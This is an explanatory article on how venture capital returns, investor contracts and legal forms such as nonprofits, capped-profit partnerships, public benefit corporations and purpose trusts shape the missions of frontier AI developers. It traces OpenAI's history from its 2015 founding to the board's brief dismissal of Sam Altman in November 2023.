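# Venture capital and public-benefit missions at frontier AI developers

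## How venture investors make money, and the legal forms AI developers use to limit them

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Several say they exist to benefit humanity and warn that their technology could be catastrophic, and the investors who fund them want an ordinary financial return. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google has owned the London laboratory DeepMind since 2014. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and has since merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

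*Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion and Anthropic more than $130 billion, according to PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investment. These sums have no precedent among private companies. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it listed in 2012, and Uber raised roughly $20 billion before 2019. How this much money affects a public mission depends partly on what the investors need to earn and partly on what the company's legal form allows them to demand.

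### The arithmetic of a venture fund

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young private companies and profit when they sell the stake or the company lists on a stock exchange. Most funds are limited partnerships. The limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, insurers and, increasingly, the investment funds of oil-rich states) promise the money and have no say in which companies get it. The venture firm picks the companies and charges an annual fee, often about 2% of the fund. It also keeps a share of the profit, which the economists Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) put at 20% or more.

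A fund also has an end date. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, a PitchBook report by Stanford, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gives the typical horizon as ten years. By then the partners should have turned every holding into cash. Among venture-backed companies that listed in the United States in 2025, the median time from first venture funding to listing was 7.85 years, according to the *2026 Yearbook* (2026), an annual survey by NVCA, the industry's trade association. A fund that first backs a company in the fund's third year may well be past its tenth year before it can sell.

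In this simplified example, which leaves out the annual fee, a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. The limited partners cannot withdraw their money for a decade and could have bought listed shares instead, so the firm aims to triple it, a return of about 11.6% a year over ten years. The results below are invented, but their distribution is typical of venture capital.

| Result | Companies | Cash back from each | Total |
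|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 12 | $0 | $0 |
| Returns the stake | 5 | $5 million | $25 million |
| Returns five times the stake | 2 | $25 million | $50 million |
| Must supply the rest | 1 | $225 million | $225 million |
| Whole fund | 20 | | $300 million |

One company has to return 45 times what the fund invested in it. Even then, the limited partners don't triple their money, because the venture firm takes 20% of the $200 million profit and leaves them with $260 million. For them to triple it, the fund would have to collect $350 million, and that one company would have to return 55 times the fund's investment.

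Suppose the $5 million bought a tenth of the winning company at a post-money valuation of $50 million. (This is the value of the whole company implied by the price of a round, including the new money.) Later rounds create new shares, so the fund's stake may have shrunk to a twentieth by the end. For that stake to be worth $225 million, the company must be worth $4.5 billion.

Suppose instead that a buyer offers $200 million for the company along the way. The founders would be rich. The fund would get $10 million, which would double its investment but barely change its total return. If the alternative is a one-in-twenty chance of reaching $4.5 billion and otherwise nothing, the fund does slightly better by refusing the offer, because its share of that gamble is worth $11.25 million on average. The founders and staff would then have a nineteen-in-twenty chance of losing everything they had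 built. The fund can lose no more than $5 million, and its calculation excludes harm to outsiders unless a court or regulator makes that harm count.

This is why a venture firm prefers a company that could become enormous to one that will probably do well. The results are consistent with this, though the best figures are old. Of all the companies ever funded by the venture firms that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, 16% had gone public and 15% had been acquired. The rest were still private or had closed. Investors can lose money when a struggling company is acquired, so the share of real successes was probably below 31%. The winners can be very large. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed in June 2026, more than all US venture-backed listings since 2016 combined, which Stanford and colleagues put at $1.5 trillion.

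As venture funds grow, they also need larger returns from their successful investments. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz raised $15 billion in new funds in the first half of 2026. A 50-fold return on a $10 million investment would once have made a fund successful, but the resulting $500 million is about 3% of the amount the firm raised. A firm of this size needs large stakes in companies worth $100 billion or more, and there are few of those outside AI.

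PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) found that early deals carry more risk and more upside, while the results of late rounds cluster toward the middle and the value a company must reach becomes very large. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter of 2026 valued the company at $965 billion post-money. For an investor in that round to triple their money, the company would have to be worth about $2.9 trillion, before accounting for dilution.

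### What the contracts give investors

Venture investors rarely buy the same shares as the founders. Kaplan and Stromberg obtained contracts signed between 1986 and 1999 for 213 financing rounds in 119 companies, and found that 204 of the rounds used convertible preferred stock. Preferred stock is paid before common stock, the ordinary class that founders and employees own, and carries special rights of consent. If it is convertible, the holder can exchange it for common stock.

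The priority matters most when a company does poorly. Suppose the fund that paid $5 million for a tenth of the company is the only holder of preferred stock. If the company sells for $20 million, the fund takes its $5 million first, instead of the $2 million that a tenth of the price would bring. If the company sells for more than $50 million, a tenth is worth more than $5 million, so the fund converts its shares to common stock. In 82 of the 213 rounds, investors had a stronger version called participating preferred, which returns their investment and also gives them a share of what is left. With it, the fund would receive $6.5 million in total from the $20 million sale.

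Control also varied with the company's performance. Boards in the sample had six members on average. Venture investors held a majority of seats in 25% of rounds and founders in 14%. In the other 61%, neither side had a majority, and outsiders whom both had agreed on held the deciding seats. Investors held a majority of votes more often, in 53% of rounds if the founders met every target and 69% if they missed them. One contract gave the investors voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed figure.

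Investors also hold protective provisions, contract terms that let them veto listed decisions, such as a sale of the company or the creation of a new share class. A founder who wants to restructure therefore needs their consent, and they can demand something in return. The provisions do not let investors run the company or set its research agenda.

Investors' strongest means of control may be deciding whether to fund the next round. Venture money comes in rounds (Series A, Series B and so on), each with a new price and a new contract, and a company that spends faster than it earns must keep raising more. In almost 15% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors paid out only part of the promised sum at signing and tied the rest to later results. In two cases they released 5% at signing. Investors could also demand their money back under 79% of the contracts, typically after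 five years. In 41% of rounds, founders had a reason to stay because their shares vested, meaning that they earned them gradually and forfeited the remainder if they left.

In 95% of rounds, the investors' preferred stock was set to convert automatically into common stock if the company went public at a high enough price. The median threshold was three times what the investors had paid. On conversion, they would lose their vetoes and reserved board seats but keep shares they could trade.

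How much of this applies to AI developers is uncertain. The median round in the sample was $4.5 million, and the 14 venture firms that supplied contracts were probably better than average. A company that many investors want to own can also refuse terms that an unknown start-up has to accept. Around 2023, Sound Ventures, an early OpenAI investor, asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic for permission to invest in Anthropic as well, a person familiar with the matter told the New York Times.

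### Who supplies the money now

Venture firms traditionally took a large stake in a company and a seat on its board. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber. Anthropic has roughly 300 investors and OpenAI roughly 230, and their later rounds were too big for most venture funds. To invest in Anthropic despite this, Menlo Ventures pooled $750 million from many small investors in 2024 through a special purpose vehicle, a fund that exists to hold shares in one company. Thrive Capital set up a similar vehicle for OpenAI.

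Much of the other money comes from institutions that are not venture funds. NVCA groups hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds (the investment funds of states), endowments and corporations as "non-traditional investors", and found that they took part in deals worth 83% of all US venture investment in 2025. That figure overstates their share of the money, since venture funds also invested in many of those deals. NVCA cautiously estimates that non-traditional investors themselves contributed at least $80 billion out of $320 billion, and probably more than $100 billion.

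Sovereign funds and large technology companies have different motives from venture funds. A sovereign fund has no ten-year deadline and may want influence or a foothold in an industry as well as a return. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia sell the computing power and chips that AI developers need, so they can earn from both their shares in developers and their sales to them. The yearbook describes a loop in which a cloud company invests billions in a developer, the developer commits much of that money to buying the company's computing services, and the cloud company books the returning money as revenue. Industry estimates suggest that up to 30% of the value of AI deals involves some version of this loop. Such a supplier can profit from a developer's growth years before any listing, and it has a commercial reason to want more training and more use regardless of the share price.

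Public shareholders invest last, buying common stock after the company lists. They vote at annual meetings and can sell on any trading day, but they have no protective provisions.

Employees are also investors, because AI developers pay them partly in shares or in options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price), which usually vest over several years. While the company stays private, employees can turn these into cash mainly through a tender offer, an organized sale in which employees and early holders sell existing shares to investors. Sales of existing shares in US start-ups of all kinds came to an estimated $106 billion in 2025, about as much as public listings brought, and the 20 most traded companies accounted for 86% of the value. Most of the wealth of a researcher who joined for the mission may therefore depend on the company's next valuation. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's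 Risk* (2026), by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, summarizes the *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) as calling such employees "superstakeholders" and predicting that they will care more about profit than about the social mission. Many individual employees will not fit that prediction.

The money is also highly concentrated. US venture investment reached $412.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and 86% of it went to AI companies, according to *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, 2026). Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* reports, citing PitchBook, that OpenAI and Anthropic alone took over 60% of the US total, but PitchBook's published figures put their share at about 53%. OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round and Anthropic raised $30 billion and $65 billion in two, for a total of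 $217 billion. That total is 61% of the $355.9 billion that went to AI companies, which may explain the higher figure. Worldwide, the two companies' share was 43%, according to data from Crunchbase, a data firm, in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026).

Even the $217 billion overstates the new money, because investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion earlier. Headline valuations also tend to be too high, since the post-money figure usually reflects the highest price in a round and some investors pay less. Still, it is very unusual for two companies to receive more than half of a country's venture investment, and AI's share has stayed high since. NVCA (2026) puts it at 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested by the end of September.

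At least 95 investors hold shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, by PitchBook's tally in the New York Times article, including Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Some of them bought from earlier holders and never took part in a funding round. Backing direct rivals used to be seen as a conflict of interest, and Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) calls it "once taboo in startup land". An investor who owns shares in both has less reason to care which one wins and more reason to want the whole field to keep growing. Such an investor could also welcome a slowdown that applied to both companies, because neither would lose ground to the other, but a fund with a ten-year life would have to wait longer for its money.

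### Legal forms that limit investors

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect the directors, and the directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders. A founder who wants a different arrangement has to build it into the company's legal form. Most of the relevant law is Delaware's, where most large US companies incorporate.

A nonprofit corporation limits investors the most because it has no owners, so nobody can hold shares in it or receive its profits. The directors usually choose their own successors. The state attorney general enforces the mission and can investigate the board, sue it, or oppose a transaction that would move charitable assets into private hands for less than they are worth. Donors and members of the public generally cannot sue, so enforcement depends on whether the attorney general decides to act. Investors cannot block a nonprofit's decisions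 because it has no shares to sell them. But this also means that an AI developer organized as a nonprofit cannot sell shares to raise the billions of dollars it needs, and the usual solution is to create a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controls.

The capped-profit company, which OpenAI used from 2019 to 2025, was a subsidiary of that kind. An investor's return stopped at a fixed multiple of the investment, and the rest went to the nonprofit. No statute defines the form, so it rests on a partnership or company agreement. Delaware allows such agreements to reduce or remove the duties that managers would otherwise owe to investors. The agreement also determines which decisions investors can block. The nonprofit parent picks the people in charge and enforces the mission, backed by the attorney general.

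In the fund example, a cap of ten times the stake would limit the return on the one great winner to $50 million, when the fund needed $225 million. The other 19 results would not change, and the fund would end with $125 million, a 25 percent gain over ten years. A cap of 50 times the stake would not have reduced the fund's return. The effect of a cap therefore depends on the multiple and on whether anyone can raise it later.

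OpenAI and Anthropic are both now public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC has stockholders, but Delaware law requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Directors meet this loose duty if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. They may therefore put safety ahead of profit without breaching their duty to stockholders, but another board could favour profit in the same situation with no greater legal risk.

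Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, 2% is about $19 billion of stock. In a listed company the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a listing would let thousands more stockholders sue. Many of them would presumably sue because the company had given up too much profit. Stockholders also elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise, so they can replace directors who balance in a way they dislike. Since 2020, a board that proposes dropping PBC status has needed only an ordinary majority vote of stockholders, down from two-thirds. Preferred stockholders may also hold protective provisions.

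A PBC alone therefore has no mission guardian, meaning a person or body that investors did not appoint and that has the power to put the stated mission above investors' returns. A purpose trust can supply one. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can take a careless trustee to court. A purpose trust serves an aim and has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so the older common law mostly refused to recognize such trusts unless the aim was charitable. Delaware now permits non-charitable purpose trusts. The trust document can name someone to enforce the purpose, and a court can appoint an enforcer if it does not.

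A trust like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over a company only through the shares it holds and the rights the company's charter gives those shares. Anthropic's trust has no financial stake, and its shares let it elect a majority of the board. The trustees don't have to answer to investors, but investors who can amend the charter can reduce the trust's role, and a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can remove the trustees.

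Guardians who override outside investors are very rare. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined them with a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Patagonia and Bosch answer to mission-driven owners but have no outside investors to override. The foundation behind the drug maker Novo Nordisk shares ownership with investors, but its aims largely match theirs.

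Critics usually say that guardians will do too little, because the company needs investors' money, its partners' cooperation and the goodwill of founders and staff. Fried and Reiter warn that guardians may also do too much. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. The decision hurt investors, as several US states sold their Unilever securities and lawsuits followed. It also led to the opposite of what the directors wanted, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently.

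Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's 2023 attempt to dismiss its chief executive as a second failure of the same type. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether guardians like OpenAI's are good for society on balance. Their point about competition holds even if guardians behave well. If only one or two developers have guardians, a rival without any can take up whatever profitable work those guardians turn down.

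## OpenAI, 2015 to 2023: from donations to capped returns

OpenAI began without investors whose interests its directors might have to override. *Introducing OpenAI*, its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, described it as a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk. Together, nine backers had committed $1 billion, including Musk, Altman, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, the investor Peter Thiel and Amazon's cloud computing arm.

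### The pledge and what donors paid

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects founders' emails made public through Musk's lawsuit and two OpenAI blog posts. The collection is incomplete, and the two sides chose much of what was released, but it is still better evidence of what the founders thought at the time than their statements since they fell out.

Musk proposed the $1 billion pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman that this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever the others did not provide. Donors gave about 13% of the pledge. TechStory, citing tax filings, puts donations from the founding through 2021 at $133.2 million, with nothing from YC Research, one of the nine backers. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI,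 2024) gives consistent figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk's lawyer put Musk's share at $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

Having no investors helped OpenAI recruit. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and their drafts admitted that the pay would be low. But on launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counter-offers and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February 2016 the founding team earned $275,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups, while Facebook was paying one candidate $800,000.

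The stake in Y Combinator was deliberate. Altman had written in June 2015 that researchers should have a large financial upside "uncorrelated to what they build", to remove some of the conflict between their own interests and the mission. A researcher paid this way gains nothing financially from releasing a model early. OpenAI gave up this safeguard in 2019, when it began offering employees a share in its own profits.

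### Why the founders turned to investors

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, explained to Musk why the budget was no longer enough. A large cluster of computers had once let Google run more experiments than a university could, but not bigger ones. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors, and the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to increase OpenAI's supply of graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, from 600 to 5,000. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had about 100,000.

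The 5,000 processors would have cost at most $18 million over the following year, which donors could have covered. Sutskever's argument rested on later hardware spending, which he expected to grow exponentially every year. He guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can outperform people at most economically valuable work) would take up to $10 billion of hardware. Altman testified that OpenAI raised just under $50 million in 2018 against a goal of $100 million, according to *The Verge*'s trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 200 years.

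More donations were available. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, noted in September 2017 that Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars, and that Brockman and Sutskever believed donations could reach hundreds of millions. One potential donor disliked the idea of a for-profit and might have given more to a nonprofit; Altman mentioned $100 million. That would have paid for a respectable laboratory, but not for one that could match Google. The published emails contain little about settling for less, and the first requirement on Sutskever's July list was having the best AI results every year. The founders needed investors both because computing was expensive and because they had decided to compete at the frontier.

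OpenAI's founders considered several ways to raise the money, including a merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up. Brockman sketched a path in which the nonprofit would become a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually a government project. In September 2017 Musk registered a public benefit corporation, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI adopted that form eight years later.

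Those talks failed over control. Musk wanted to own more than half of the equity and be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members and his influence fell to about a quarter. Sutskever and Brockman answered on 20 September that the structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, whatever his current intentions. They also told Altman that they could not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, since his reasons kept changing.

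Their self-criticism matters most for the question of money and mission. They wrote that they had not pressed the point about control earlier because the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions and their equity had seemed good enough. By their own account, expected wealth had made two people at the centre of the project careless about who would control the technology, even though no shares existed yet and no investor had asked for anything.

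Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their start-up. He had already suspended his quarterly donations that year, and Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. The others went back to the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI has mission guardians because it began as a nonprofit, not because it deliberately chose them. The emails support this, showing that the founders were ready to move to a for-profit company in 2017 and that the nonprofit board stayed in control because they could not agree on who should control the for-profit.

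In January 2018, OpenAI considered an initial coin offering, a sale of newly created digital tokens to the public. Its safety team objected, and Musk refused to support the plan, predicting a massive loss of credibility. He now thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to the carmaker and use its revenue for funding. He doubted that OpenAI should turn to ordinary investors, because they might push too hard in the wrong directions. Musk called this exactly right. But Tesla had investors too, and Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that its duty to them did not match OpenAI's mission.

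Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI says he left after failing to get majority equity and full control. The emails support the claim that he demanded both, but they also show a second motive. Musk repeatedly wrote that OpenAI could not raise enough money to matter, and in December 2018 he told its leaders to find billions a year immediately "or forget it".

Brockman had reported better news in January. The people he and Sutskever approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. In the same email, he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and urged his colleagues to try to remain a nonprofit. Over the next year, they built a structure meant to bring in investment while keeping the nonprofit.

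### The Charter

Before taking any investment, OpenAI set out the mission the money would serve in the OpenAI Charter. Altman sent Musk the text on 2 April 2018, about a week before its planned release. In it, OpenAI commits to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, states that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity, and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

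In the charter's best-known clause, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would be agreed case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

This is a remarkable promise for a company with investors, since keeping it could make their stakes worthless. It is also easy to avoid, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival shares its values and is close to building AGI, and the clause gives nobody outside the company a way to enforce it. In 2018 the rival most likely to get ahead was Google's DeepMind, which Sutskever and Brockman were unlikely to call value-aligned. Only months earlier, they had written that they feared its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

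The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to keep raising money. It says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also says that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources". Directors could therefore have cited the Charter to support either slowing down or raising another billion dollars.

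### How the capped-profit company worked

By March 2018, according to Zilis's notes, Altman was designing an investment for four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times what they put in. The companies seemed willing "just for access reasons", which suggests that they wanted the technology at least as much as the profit. A year later OpenAI created a limited partnership, which it called a "capped-profit" company, on terms set out in *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019).

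The nonprofit ran the partnership as its general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Each limited partner negotiated a maximum return in advance. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit's board governed the partnership, and only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of limited partners and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their money.

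Altman assured Musk before the announcement that all investors understood they "should never expect a profit". This warning is useful legal protection, because an investor who has signed it will struggle to claim surprise if the board later puts safety first. But it is poor evidence of what investors hoped for, since there is no need to negotiate a cap on profits that nobody expects.

Hoffman's charitable foundation and Vinod Khosla's venture firm, Khosla Ventures, led the first round. Hoffman also sat on the nonprofit's board, and the voting rule was meant to handle this kind of overlap.

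In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI admitted that it had not been able to raise enough as a nonprofit and had feared that becoming an ordinary company would mean giving up its mission. The draft also allowed for some early revenue, such as licensing. OpenAI cut both passages from the published version and wrote that it hoped to work out how to create a return only once it had built safe AGI, but it had a commercial partner within four months.

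### Microsoft's investments

Microsoft had dealt with OpenAI before. In September 2016 it offered $60 million of computing for $10 million if OpenAI would evaluate and promote Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft soon dropped the demand for promotion. OpenAI could refuse a supplier's conditions then because it needed relatively little.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion outside the first round, with a separate cap on its returns. It also became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI. In Fortune (2019), Brockman defended the arrangement by saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license a given technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI could refuse any single licence, but it would still need some kind of income because Microsoft's money would run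 out.

Two larger investments followed. The figures below come from *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial summary of the court record that draws on the judge's pretrial ruling. The third column shows what the summary calls the "target redemption", which appears to be the most Microsoft could receive.

| Date | Invested | Target redemption | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
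| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

The total matches the goal in Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which Bloomberg reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The multiples also fit Altman's 2021 remark, recorded in *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, that the cap was in "single digits now". However, a filing by Musk's lawyers, reproduced in *Highlights musk v altman openai*, puts the cap on the first $1 billion at $500 billion. The $20 billion figure is more likely to be right, because with it the three targets add up to Microsoft's own total.

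### When the cap starts to matter

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used when OpenAI announced the structure. How much OpenAI must grow before the cap applies depends on dilution. Suppose, with invented figures, that the $10 million bought 1% of OpenAI at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and that the interest behaved like an ordinary share until it reached the cap. OpenAI would have to be worth $100 billion for the stake to reach $1 billion if it issued no more shares, or $200 billion if later rounds halved the stake to 0.5%.

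The rise in OpenAI's value needed for an investor to reach the cap equals the cap divided by the fraction of the original stake that the investor still has. If four later rounds each sold 20% of the company, the investor would keep 41% of the original stake, and OpenAI's value would have to rise 244-fold to reach a 100-fold cap. The table applies the same rule to Microsoft's caps.

| Cap | Rise in company value needed, no dilution | Rise needed if the stake halves | Yearly return if the investor reaches the cap in ten years |
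|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 100-fold | 200-fold | 58% |
| 20 times | 20-fold | 40-fold | 35% |
| 6 times | 6-fold | 12-fold | 20% |

These are very high ceilings by the standards of venture capital. The example fund described earlier needed 45 times its stake from its one big winner, so a cap of 100 times would not have reduced its return. The contracts Kaplan and Stromberg studied usually set the conversion threshold at three times the purchase price, which suggests a more modest standard of success. Musk put OpenAI's valuation at $20 billion in October 2022, more than three years after the first round. An investor who had entered at the hypothetical $1 billion valuation would then have held a stake worth at most 20 times the investment, a fifth of the cap.

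Microsoft invested $10 billion at a stage when few companies still have room to grow sixfold, so the lower multiple of six was less strict than it looks. The cap was also set to rise by 20% a year, which would have taken it from $60 billion to $149 billion after five increases and $372 billion after ten. A cap that grows this fast limits how quickly an investor can earn but sets no final limit on the amount. The example fund was aiming for 11.6% a year, so the cap might never have affected an investor with the same target.

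### The dispute over the design

OpenAI's best argument for the capped-profit company is that it succeeded in raising money. Microsoft alone put in nearly 100 times what donors had given. The nonprofit kept a claim, on the public's behalf, to everything above the caps, and OpenAI predicted that success would produce "orders of magnitude more value" than the company owed to investors and staff. If it had been right, the nonprofit would have become by far the largest beneficiary without having to raise the capital itself.

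Critics replied that a cap of 100 hardly changes what investors want. TechCrunch reported worries on the first day that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. Suppose an investor with $10 million at stake can either take a certain fivefold return, worth $50 million, or let the company take a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of a hundredfold return and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth $100 million on average, and the cap of 100 does not reduce that. With a cap of 20, the same gamble would be worth $20 million, and the investor would prefer the certain return.

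The objection weakens if the possible return is larger. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a thousandfold return is also worth $100 million without a cap, but only $10 million with a cap of 100. Investors who believed OpenAI's own account of AGI therefore made a real sacrifice by accepting the cap, while those who expected a very successful software company gave up almost nothing and wanted the same growth and speed as any other venture investor.

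OpenAI defended the 100x cap as "commensurate with the risks in front of us" and promised lower multiples later. It kept that promise with Microsoft, at least until it agreed to the yearly increase. But the caps were only terms in private contracts, and OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might update the structure as the world changed. It removed the caps in the recapitalization of October 2025.

The public's claim on profits also came last. According to the same unofficial court summary, the combined cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors would receive all returns up to that amount before the nonprofit received the remainder. OpenAI could therefore have become one of the most profitable companies in the world and still have paid the nonprofit nothing for years.

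Microsoft's investments also came with rights to OpenAI's technology and a role in supplying its computing. The $92 billion cap did not apply to what Microsoft earned by selling products built on the models, or cloud services to the people who used them. Microsoft would therefore still have wanted more models and more customers, even if the cap had made it indifferent to the value of its stake.

OpenAI's stronger defence is that its board kept control. When Musk complained of a "bait and switch" in October 2022, Altman answered that he had seen no other way to raise the capital and still "give the AGI to humanity". He added that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. Few venture-backed companies have given their directors such a power. Using it would have severely damaged the company, because investors who had lost everything would have been unlikely to pay for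 the next cluster of processors, and employees would have lost their stakes too. The directors first tested their control in November 2023 with a much smaller step, when they dismissed Altman.

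## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but agreed to reinstate him within five days, after investors and nearly all of the staff opposed the decision. The dismissal is the only time that a nonprofit board has used its legal authority over a frontier AI developer against the wishes of investors.

### The five days

On the morning of Friday, 17 November, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent and held no equity in it: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. At noon, Sutskever and the three independent directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, who chaired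 the board, was not on the call.

OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and offered no examples. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It expected Brockman to step down as chair but keep his job, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of the director of research.

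Microsoft, which held 49% of the for-profit company, had only a few minutes' warning of the dismissal. It declared its commitment to OpenAI that day while privately pressing the directors to take Altman back, according to Fried and Reiter. Thrive Capital and other investors also campaigned for his return, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

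As interim chief executive, Murati pushed for the return of Altman and Brockman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fortune (2026) describes text messages from that week in which Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad." On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. They told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend OpenAI's mission.

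Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. It also promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, according to the *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025). On Monday, about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who three days after the dismissal publicly expressed regret for his part in it.

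On 22 November, the directors reinstated Altman as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but gave it up in July 2024 because of antitrust concerns.

### Why the directors acted

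The directors cited a lack of candour, but press reports that week described a fight over how quickly OpenAI was turning its research into products. Drawing on those reports, Fried and Reiter write that safety was apparently part of the motive. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner, for example, over a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

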